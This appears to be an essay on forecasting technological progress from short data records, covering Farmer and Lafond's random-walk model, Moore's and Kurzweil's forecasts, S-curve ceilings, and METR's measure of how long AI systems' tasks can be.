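Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare two ways of adding noise to Moore's law. They apply the law to costs and work with y, the natural logarithm of the cost. The usual regression is

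yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

and their alternative, a random walk with drift, is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In both models, μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper, and e and n are random shocks. Without the shocks, both models would give the same straight line. In the regression, a shock lasts one year and the cost then returns to the line. In the random walk, each year's cost is the starting point for the next, so shocks accumulate and the cost has no fixed line to return to.

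The random walk also gives a different forecast, which starts from the latest value and adds the average past change for each year ahead. This average is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the values in between don't affect it. They are used only to estimate K, the typical size of the yearly shocks.

Fitting a line to a random walk can produce a convincing trend where there is none. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that regressing a random walk with no drift on time gives an R-squared of around 0.44, however long the series is. With independent noise, R-squared would fall towards zero as more years were added. The scatter around the line fitted to a random walk is only about 14% of the original variation, so the line seems to account for most of the variation. Standard tests for a trend are also strongly biased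 towards finding one in such data.

Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, show how treating dependent values as independent affects a forecast. They fitted one line to American output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, using about 40 quarterly values for each, and extended both to the late 1980s. The two forecasts were far apart, and neither was close to the actual figure, which fell outside the error bands. Forty independent values would have been plenty, but each quarter's output builds on the previous quarter's, and unexpected growth in one year had permanently raised the level from which later growth began.

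The same danger arises when forecasters relate cost to total past production instead of time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fitted such curves to 51 products. A standard check indicated that the close fit might be spurious for about half of the products, so the team worked with yearly changes in cost, as Farmer and Lafond had done.

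### How the error grows

If m is the number of past yearly changes and τ is the number of years ahead, Farmer and Lafond's formula for the average squared error of a random-walk forecast is

average of (error / K̂)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K̂ is the estimate of K from those m changes. The first τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true drift. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, because a small mistake about the yearly rate adds up over the years ahead. This term is the larger one when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for having to estimate K as well. The table gives the square root of the result, which is the typical error as a multiple of K̂.

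| Years ahead | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 16 | Unlimited past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |

With four annual values (m = 3), the formula divides by zero. Errors then follow a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose tails are so heavy that the average squared error is infinite. A forecaster can still calculate a 95% range from so few points, but the occasional error outside it can be enormous.

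The three-point example has two changes, 1.1 and 0.8, so K̂ is 0.21 doublings. The random-walk forecast at time 5 is 4.75 doublings, almost the same as before, but the 95% interval now runs from −2.6 to 12.1 doublings, or from a sixth of the starting level to about 4,500 times it. With ten points and equally variable yearly changes, the interval would be about ±1 doubling, compared with ±0.38 for the regression. Under either model, ten points are enough for a useful forecast three years ahead, but three are not.

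### Fifty-three technologies together

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polyester, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From every possible starting year, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

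Most of the records were only 15 or 20 years long, too short to test the model one technology at a time. But the formula gives errors as multiples of K̂, so an error for milk, whose cost fluctuated by about 2% a year, can be compared with one for memory chips, which fluctuated by more than a third. This let Farmer and Lafond pool the errors for all technologies and horizons and check them against a single predicted distribution.

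The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The yearly shocks were also not fully independent, since fast years tended to follow fast years. When Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year, a value of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons. They chose 0.63 to produce this match, so it is less impressive than a true prediction, although a single value could easily have failed to fit 20 horizons at once. Estimates of θ from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, which the pooled errors ruled out, and Farmer and Lafond could not establish that the model was correctly specified.

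The forecast errors also shrank as the records got longer, up to 16 yearly changes, which was the most that could be tested widely. If rates of progress had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

Each technology's central forecast still comes from its own record, but pooling makes the error range trustworthy, because the range has been roughly right for dozens of other technologies. Six data points from one technology could not establish this. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with costs falling by about 10% a year. They gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

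A forecast's typical error can be large even when the direction of the trend is clear. The price of memory chips fell by 0.45 a year on the natural logarithmic scale, or by a factor of 90 over ten years. A ten-year forecast from five yearly changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about eight, even if K were known exactly. A forecaster could be fairly confident that the price would fall very far, but would have little idea whether it would fall tenfold or several hundredfold. Technologies that improved faster were generally less predictable, so forecasts for computer hardware should have wider error ranges than those for most other technologies.

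Pooling works only if a new case resembles the cases in the pool. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and only four are electronic hardware. More seriously, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies after looking at their whole records. One was nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known to leave it out, so the test shows how reliable the forecasts are for technologies that went on to improve. It is weaker evidence of whether a technology that has improved for five years will keep improving.

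### Moore's five points

Gordon Moore's original forecast is the best reason to doubt this caution. Integrated circuits were only a few years old when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He predicted that the number of components per circuit that gave the lowest cost per component would double every year for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew the line through five points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a circuit of 50 to 60 components. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said he noticed the doubling while writing the article.

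Moore's 1965 forecast that the most complex circuits would have about 65,000 components by 1975 was very good. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) looked back at the most complex circuits on sale between 1965 and 1975 and found them scattered close to the line he had predicted. The most complex in 1975 was a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast, which meant about nine doublings instead of ten.

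The five points alone did not justify such accuracy. If they are dated 1959 and each year from 1962 to 1965, and are assumed to scatter around the line by 0.2 doublings, the regression formula gives a 95% interval for 1975 of about 18,000 to 235,000 components, a factor of 3.6 either way. A random walk with yearly shocks of the same size gives a factor of nearly ten either way. The forecast also relied heavily on the first point, which was not an integrated circuit. Without it, the regression interval would widen to a factor of 23 either way. Moore wrote in 1995 that he "did not expect much precision" and mainly wanted to persuade people that the technology had a future.

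Moore had more than five data points to go on, because he also knew why the number of components per chip was rising. Putting more components on a chip spread the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, until defects ruined so many chips that the cost per component rose again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Better manufacturing would raise that number, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

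He also checked whether anything would prevent manufacturers from putting 65,000 components on a chip. They could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers were already an inch or more across, and existing optical methods could print the components. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making every chip work, although the engineering effort required had not yet been worth the money. Heat would be manageable because the circuits were flat and every component was close to a surface that could be cooled.

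These arguments gave good reason to think that the trend would not hit a barrier before 65,000 components per chip, but they did not show that getting there would take ten years rather than seven or twenty. Moore got the date from the slope of the line, and he may have been partly lucky. Other people in 1965 must have drawn lines through five points for other technologies, and the predictions that failed have mostly been forgotten.

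### The revision of 1975

By 1975 Moore had 16 years of data. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divided the growth into its sources, which was more useful than fitting another line.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | No change in the trend |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | No change in the trend |
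| Cleverness in circuits and devices | About 100 | 6.7 | At most another factor of four |
| All three together | About 65,000 | 16.0 | Slower growth |

"Cleverness" mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on wiring and gaps between components. The memory chip of 1975, a charge-coupled device, packed its components almost side by side, leaving hardly any space to save. Moore concluded that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The total component counts alone showed 16 years of steady annual doubling and gave no reason to expect a change.

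The new forecast correctly predicted a slowdown but placed it too late. Moore allowed another five years of annual doubling because he knew that Intel, the company he had co-founded, was about to announce a much larger charge-coupled memory and was working on one larger still. Engineers then discovered that radiation from the packaging could erase stored data, especially in this type of memory. The new chips never went on sale as memories, and growth slowed immediately. In 1995 Moore said that he should have trusted his own calculation, which had called for an immediate change. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or about one every 21 months, and he found that the industry had kept very close to that rate for the next twenty years.

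Mollick (2006) contrasts this history of revision with Moore's law's reputation as "the only stable ruler" in a changing industry. That reputation makes later data harder to interpret. The Computer History Museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy because engineers came to treat it as a target. Once companies plan their products to match a trend, another data point that fits is weaker evidence that the technology would have followed the trend without those plans.

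### Stage histories have even less to go on

Thompson's history has three stages, as many as the worked example has points, but it has no values from which to calculate a slope or scatter. Numbering the stages 1, 2 and 3 would give an R-squared of 1 only because those numbers are evenly spaced.

The order of the stages carries some information. If a property of computers took an independent random value in each era, three eras would still show a steady rise or a steady fall one time in three. If the property instead moved up or down from its previous value with equal chance, as in a random walk without drift, this would happen half the time.

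| Number of eras | Chance of a steady rise or fall, independent values | Chance of a steady rise or fall, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Thompson in 2020) | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 (the scheme Haigh criticises) | 1 in 12 | 1 in 4 |
| 6 (The Next Platform's list) | 1 in 360 | 1 in 16 |

The random walk is the more realistic comparison, because people design new computers by changing the ones they know. A historian can also look at many properties, such as size, price, distance from the user, number of users per machine and time spent waiting. With five unrelated properties, the chance that at least one would move in one direction across three eras is 87% if the values are independent and 97% if they follow random walks. Real properties overlap (small computers tend to be cheap), so the true chance is lower, but finding such a property is still unsurprising. A list of six eras is better evidence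 of a direction, provided that the historian chose the property before choosing the eras.

Moore's success suggests that a short record can support a good forecast if someone understands what is producing the changes. Thompson also had a reason beyond his three points, but it concerned only access. Even a successful numerical forecast may reveal little about the next kind of machine. Moore's article predicted that integrated circuits would lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", but it did not settle which, and these were the two main alternatives for the next sixty years.

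A historian could also apply Farmer and Lafond's method of pooling to stage histories. They could collect histories from many industries, using a rule fixed in advance, and count how often a property that had changed in one direction over three stages did so again in the fourth. This would give a rough success rate for this kind of argument, which a single comparison with car makers can't provide.

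## One curve through five generations of hardware

The inventor Ray Kurzweil divided the history of computing into five generations of hardware and tracked how much computing speed $1,000 buys across them, adjusted for inflation. He made the argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and drew one curve through all five generations. Because he gives numbers as well as names, we can check his history against other records.

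### Better tools and more money

Kurzweil's first generation was electromechanical machines like those that processed the 1890 American census. Next came relay machines, which calculated with electrically operated switches, and then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He thought a sixth kind of hardware would then take over, as new kinds had "at least four times" before.

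On a logarithmic scale his points did not form a straight line. They curved upwards, because computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His fitted curve gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y as

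10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

This comes to one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

He explains the growth by feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, so each advance speeds up the next. In his model, computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (W), and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

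V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, which is exponential growth at the fixed rate C₁C₂. Better tools alone therefore produce a constant doubling time. To make growth accelerate, Kurzweil adds spending on computers (N), which he assumes is also growing exponentially:

dW/dt = C₂NV

The growth rate is now C₁C₂N, so it rises in proportion to spending. If computing power doubles every four years and spending doubles every ten, then ten years later computing power will double every two years, and ten years after that every year. (The solution printed in the essay is slightly wrong. Its logarithm rises with the square of time, whereas these equations do give a double exponential.)

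The acceleration in this model comes entirely from growing spending on computers. That spending can outgrow the economy for decades but not indefinitely, and once it levels off, the model returns to ordinary exponential growth. Even exponential growth depends on each unit of computing power adding as much knowledge as the last. If discoveries became harder, so that knowledge accumulated at a rate proportional to the square root of V, computing power would eventually grow only as the square of time.

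### How S-curves add up to a longer curve

Kurzweil accepts that each kind of hardware follows an S-curve. In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he describes how manufacturers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors then replaced them. A line drawn over the successive S-curves is called an envelope curve, and it can keep rising after each S-curve beneath it has flattened.

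Suppose one technology improves a thousandfold over 20 years and then levels off. A second overtakes it and improves another thousandfold over the next 20 years, and a third does the same. The envelope then rises by a factor of 1,000 every 20 years, or doubles about every two years. If the third technology made its thousandfold gain in only ten years, the envelope would steepen. If it gained only a factor of ten in 20 years, the doubling time would stretch to six years. The slope depends on how much each technology improves and how long that takes, and one technology's S-curve doesn't determine either of these for the next.

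In *There Will Be No Singularity*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2011) objects that growth is slow between S-curves. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) adds that a chain of S-curves usually forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his calculations, the small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and become briefer as it approaches its ceiling. He infers that a technology is about 87% exhausted when its products begin to replace each other three times as often as before. Kurzweil would take the same change as a sign of acceleration.

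Modis's published examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves. Both had fairly obvious limits, set by the number of stable elements and the room for track in Italy. These examples show that a chain of S-curves can level off, but the limit for computing may be much further off.

### One bend or several

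The most careful long record is the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers 253 devices. Nordhaus measured how fast each could do standard tasks, from addition on early calculators to suites of programs on modern machines, and linked the results into one index. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds scores about 1. To check that the links had not distorted the index, he had a Dell personal computer do additions and multiplications directly. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on the index.

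The early part of the record is much weaker. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the speed and price data reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for early machines differed by up to a factor of three. For the years after 1945, he could use army technical manuals and several earlier surveys.

The table converts his yearly rates of decline in the cost of computing into doubling times for computing per dollar and compares them with the doubling times Kurzweil's formula gives at the middle of each period.

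| Period | Yearly fall in cost, logarithmic (Nordhaus) | Doubling time (Nordhaus) | Doubling time (Kurzweil's formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
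| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The two columns of doubling times differ most before 1945. Kurzweil's formula implies that a dollar bought about 6,000 times as much computing in 1940 as in 1900. Nordhaus found that the cost hardly fell, and estimated that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. His best estimate for the start of rapid growth is 1944, though a neighbouring year would fit nearly as well. The investor Steve Jurvetson, in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), uses the same kind of chart as Kurzweil to argue that the Depression and the world wars did not meaningfully affect the long-term trend. This is hard to accept if the trend began during the Second World War.

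The growth rate of computing rose suddenly in 1945, then fell for three decades. It more than tripled around 1985 and has since eased a little. Both accelerations are statistically clear, but Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown between them.

In his lecture *What Next?* (1999), Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, had already divided the record into three straight lines. Performance for a given price doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. Gray and Nordhaus agree closely about 1985 but disagree about the years before the war, where the data are poorest and Kurzweil's curve most needs support. Without those years, the main evidence for acceleration is the single jump in the 1980s.

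In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested more formally whether the doubling time is constant. They used six series on data storage, data transmission and calculation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They included only machines that set a record in their time, and allowed for deviations from the trend to persist from one machine to the next. They rejected a constant doubling time in all six series.

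They then compared three kinds of faster growth:

- In a hyperbola, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero on a definite date. Performance would then be infinite, so the pattern has to break down earlier.
- Kurzweil's double exponential also speeds up, but performance stays finite at every date.
- The third option is two straight lines that meet at a break.

On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the two straight lines did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to decide between the models. Nagy and colleagues thought the double exponential might still forecast best, because a model that allows one break gives no reason to rule out another. They also passed on Jurvetson's warning that anyone who picks the segments by eye can tell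 almost any story.

There is good evidence that computing did not improve at one steady rate for a century, but much weaker evidence that its improvement accelerates continuously. The distinction hardly matters for describing the past, but it greatly affects forecasts. If computing per dollar kept growing at the rate Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000, it would rise by a factor of about 3 trillion by 2050. With the accelerating growth in his formula, that factor is 54,000 times higher.

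Actual progress since 2000 has been slower than either. AMD's Radeon RX 7600, a graphics card released in 2023 at $269, performs about 21.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or 80 trillion per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives over a hundred times as much for that year. From the formula's value for 2000 to the card in 2023, computing per dollar doubled about every 18 months. Even that rate is too fast, because the card's price doesn't include the rest of the computer it needs.

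Kurzweil has a partial defence, because he specified that his figures from 2000 onwards count the simpler calculations used in neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper. On that basis the card lies close to his curve, but only because the definition of a calculation changes partway along it. The same ambiguity affects more recent comparisons. AMD's RX 9060 XT, released in 2025 at $299, performs 25.6 trillion 32-bit operations a second. That is only 7% more per dollar than the 2023 card, whereas the formula predicted nearly five times as much. AMD improved low-precision arithmetic, which neural networks use, by much more than it improved 32-bit arithmetic.

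### Four handovers

Kurzweil plots dozens of machines, but they span five generations of hardware and therefore only four transitions from one generation to the next. The machines are good evidence of how fast hardware improved within each generation. They are much weaker evidence about whether another generation will arrive, because all the transistor computers together are evidence of only one transition.

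Some of the four also fit poorly with his account that a new kind of hardware takes over when the old one nears its natural limit. In Nordhaus's data, relay computers run from 1939 to 1944 and vacuum-tube computers start in 1942, so relays hardly had time to reach a limit before something much faster replaced them. Physicists at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, only a year after the ENIAC, one of the first large vacuum-tube computers. In both cases the successor existed or was being developed before the older hardware reached its limit. That timing was fortunate and doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready when one is needed.

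Growth also did not consistently speed up when one generation of hardware replaced another. It accelerated around the time relays and tubes arrived, but slowed during the change to transistors and again during the change to integrated circuits. The acceleration of 1985 came entirely within the last generation. Nordhaus points out that the huge gains of the three decades before he wrote came from refining one basic technology, that of Intel's first microprocessor and its descendants. New generations may have kept growth going, but most of the later acceleration had another cause.

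If each handover had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of four successes in a row would be p⁴, which is 5% when p is 0.47. Four successes out of four are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with the next handover being slightly more likely to fail than succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, gives the next handover a 5/6 chance of success. If relays don't count as a full generation, there were only three handovers, so 0.47 falls to 0.37 and 5/6 falls to 4/5.

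Even these figures are generous because of selection bias. If computing had stalled in 1960, nobody would have proposed a law based on its shifts from one kind of hardware to the next. According to *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, many technologies have broken the law of accelerating returns, and Kurzweil doesn't mention them. A fair count of how often a successor arrived in time would include those technologies.

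Kurzweil had more evidence than the count of generations, much as Moore had more than his data points in 1965. He named technologies that researchers were already working on, including carbon nanotubes and optical, DNA and quantum computing, and called it "obvious" that the sixth generation would build circuits in three dimensions. Manufacturers now stack memory cells hundreds of layers deep and have begun to stack processors. But nearly all computing in 2026 still runs on integrated circuits made of silicon transistors. Much of the recent gain has come from graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and are, in Dosi's terms, a new trajectory within the old paradigm. Kurzweil separated his first five generations by the component that does the switching, and by that standard the sixth has not yet taken over.

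### The countdown chart

Kurzweil applied the same law to all of history. He expects it to lead, in 2045, to the Singularity, a period of technological change so rapid and profound that it breaks with everything before it. The chart "Countdown to Singularity" in his 2005 book plots milestones from the origin of life to modern inventions. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

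The way people compile a list can produce such a line. Suppose a writer picks three milestones for every factor of ten in time, at 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 536, 249, 115, 54, 25 and 12 years, each about 54% of the time from the earlier event to the present. On logarithmic axes, these points form a straight line. To produce it, the writer only has to give the last century about as much space as the nine centuries before it. This is common because recent events are better documented and seem more important, and hindsight also affects the choice. A writer in 1500 with the same habit would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking toward zero in 1500.

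The axes also limit where the points can go. If a milestone happened 100 years ago and the next one has already happened, the gap between them is at most 100 years, so no point can lie above the diagonal. The chart covers about eight powers of ten, so a point that lies below the diagonal by a factor of five still looks close to it.

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a log-log line shows only that change accelerated in the past and can't validly be extended. He gave the writer Kevin Kelly the same answer in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006).

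Kurzweil is right that the line cannot be extended into the future, because a logarithmic scale of years ago cannot show future dates. But Drum extended it only to the present. If the line describes past change, it should also describe the 30 years before 2005, and inventions plainly did not speed up to one a week in that time. Kurzweil pointed to better evidence, a chart that plots how long the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use against ordinary dates. Those times were measured, but they show how fast people adopt inventions, not how often important ones appear.

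Kurzweil responded in the 2005 book to the charge that he had picked events to suit his line. He said that fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, produced much the same line. Their agreement makes it unlikely that he simply invented the pattern, but the lists are not independent measurements because their compilers drew on the same scholarship. One list came from Modis, who had combined twelve other sources with a list of his own, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. Modis generally dated each milestone by averaging a cluster of events.

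Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his milestones, fitting an S-curve that put the peak rate of change at around 1990. In 2012 he calculated that if the exponential pattern continued, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. Nobody has compiled a list of milestones for 2025. His peak is also open to doubt, because historians need time to recognise a milestone, so any list is likely to have fewer entries for the years just before it was compiled.

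Some of the acceleration must be real. For most of the history of life there was nothing more complex than single cells, and people changed far more in the last ten thousand years than in the ten thousand before. A historian could test whether change was still speeding up in the twentieth century by comparing old and new editions of one encyclopedia. If the 1910 edition lists many milestones for the 1890s and the 2010 edition lists few, much of the crowding of milestones near the present comes from editors giving more weight to recent events.

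### The exchange with Allen and Greaves

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT's *Technology Review* in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil's law is a generalisation about the past and, unlike a law of physics, may stop holding at any time. They also thought that faster hardware would not be enough, because software as capable as a person would require a scientific understanding of the mind. They expected progress towards that understanding to slow down as each discovery about the brain revealed more complexity, an effect they called the complexity brake.

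Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a few days later, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that software improves quickly too, and cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is only one problem, but it refutes the idea that only hardware improves exponentially. He also argued that the brain's design is simpler than the brain itself, because the genome that specifies it is small. He had earlier estimated its size at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression.

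The companies behind today's chatbots trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text without first working out how people think. This counts against the assumptions of both Allen and Greaves, who thought human-level software would have to wait for a science of cognition, and Kurzweil, who considered copying the brain's methods the most promising route. It supports Kurzweil's case that cheap computing matters a great deal, but it doesn't answer the objection that his law might stop holding.

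Kurzweil answered that objection by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but physicists can predict the pressure of the whole gas very accurately. He thought the overall trend in computing was predictable in the same way, even though individual inventions are not. The pressure of a gas is predictable because a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and their separate motions average out. The many small improvements within one generation of hardware might average out in a similar way. But four handovers between generations are too few to average out, and a single failure would be enough to bend the curve.

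## The same early data can fit endless growth or a plateau

Early data rarely show whether a trend will level off, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost the same curve as an exponential. The main current dispute of this kind is over a chart that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR fits exponential growth to it, but in February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a plateau to the same data.

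### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The logistic S-curve with ceiling K is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 hardly changes the result:

y ≈ K e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt)

Well before its inflection point t₀, a logistic curve with growth rate r and ceiling K is nearly exponential, with a starting level of about K e^(−rt₀). Early data can determine r and the starting level, but many combinations of K and t₀ give the same starting level. For example, doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

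The S-curve falls below the matching exponential by the fraction y/K, so it is 1% lower at 1% of its ceiling and 10% lower at 10%. The table compares the earlier household example, which has a ceiling of 1,000, with two other quantities that start at 1 and double every year at first.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
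| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 999 | 91,294 | 1,048,576 |

A forecaster in year 6 whose measurements were off by 10% could not tell these curves apart, although two of them differ by a factor of a thousand in year 20. R-squared would not help, because a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the first curve up to year 6 has an R-squared above 0.999.

Fitting an S-curve anyway will usually produce a ceiling, but an unreliable one. Three equally spaced measurements y₁, y₂ and y₃ are enough to calculate it:

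K = (y₂²(y₁ + y₃) − 2y₁y₂y₃) / (y₂² − y₁y₃)

For years 0, 3 and 6 of the first curve, y₂² is 63.1 and y₁y₃ is 60.2. The denominator is the small difference between them, so a slight error in any measurement changes it a lot.

| Error in the year 6 measurement | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 5% too low | 467 |
| None | 1,000 |
| 3% too high | 2,719 |
| 4% too high | 6,063 |
| 5% too high | No ceiling |

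With measurements from years 0, 6 and 12, by which time the curve has reached 80% of its ceiling, the same 5% errors give ceilings of 937 and 1,065. Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). As a rule of thumb, they found that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. The rule is of little use to a forecaster, who has to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the range.

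### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks, running each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each AI model they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that the task takes a person:

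p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model has a 70% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 30% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about six minutes.

This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how one AI model performs on tasks of different lengths. The plateau argument is about a second curve, which plots the horizons of many models against their release dates.

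A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. It doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are self-contained and have answers a program can check. The human times are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who already knows the code would need.

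In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post about a later revision, notes that only six data points supported this possible speed-up.

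### The slope depends on the start date

For the January 2026 revision, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, measured 14 models again, and published doubling times for three periods.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
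| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(For the first row of the new column, METR used the old estimates for models from before 2023.)

These differences become very large in a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Two years of growth at the three rates would raise that to about 70, 255 or 1,610 hours, a range from under two working weeks to most of a working year.

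The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the line steeper, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Errors in the human times matter less for the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole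 line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

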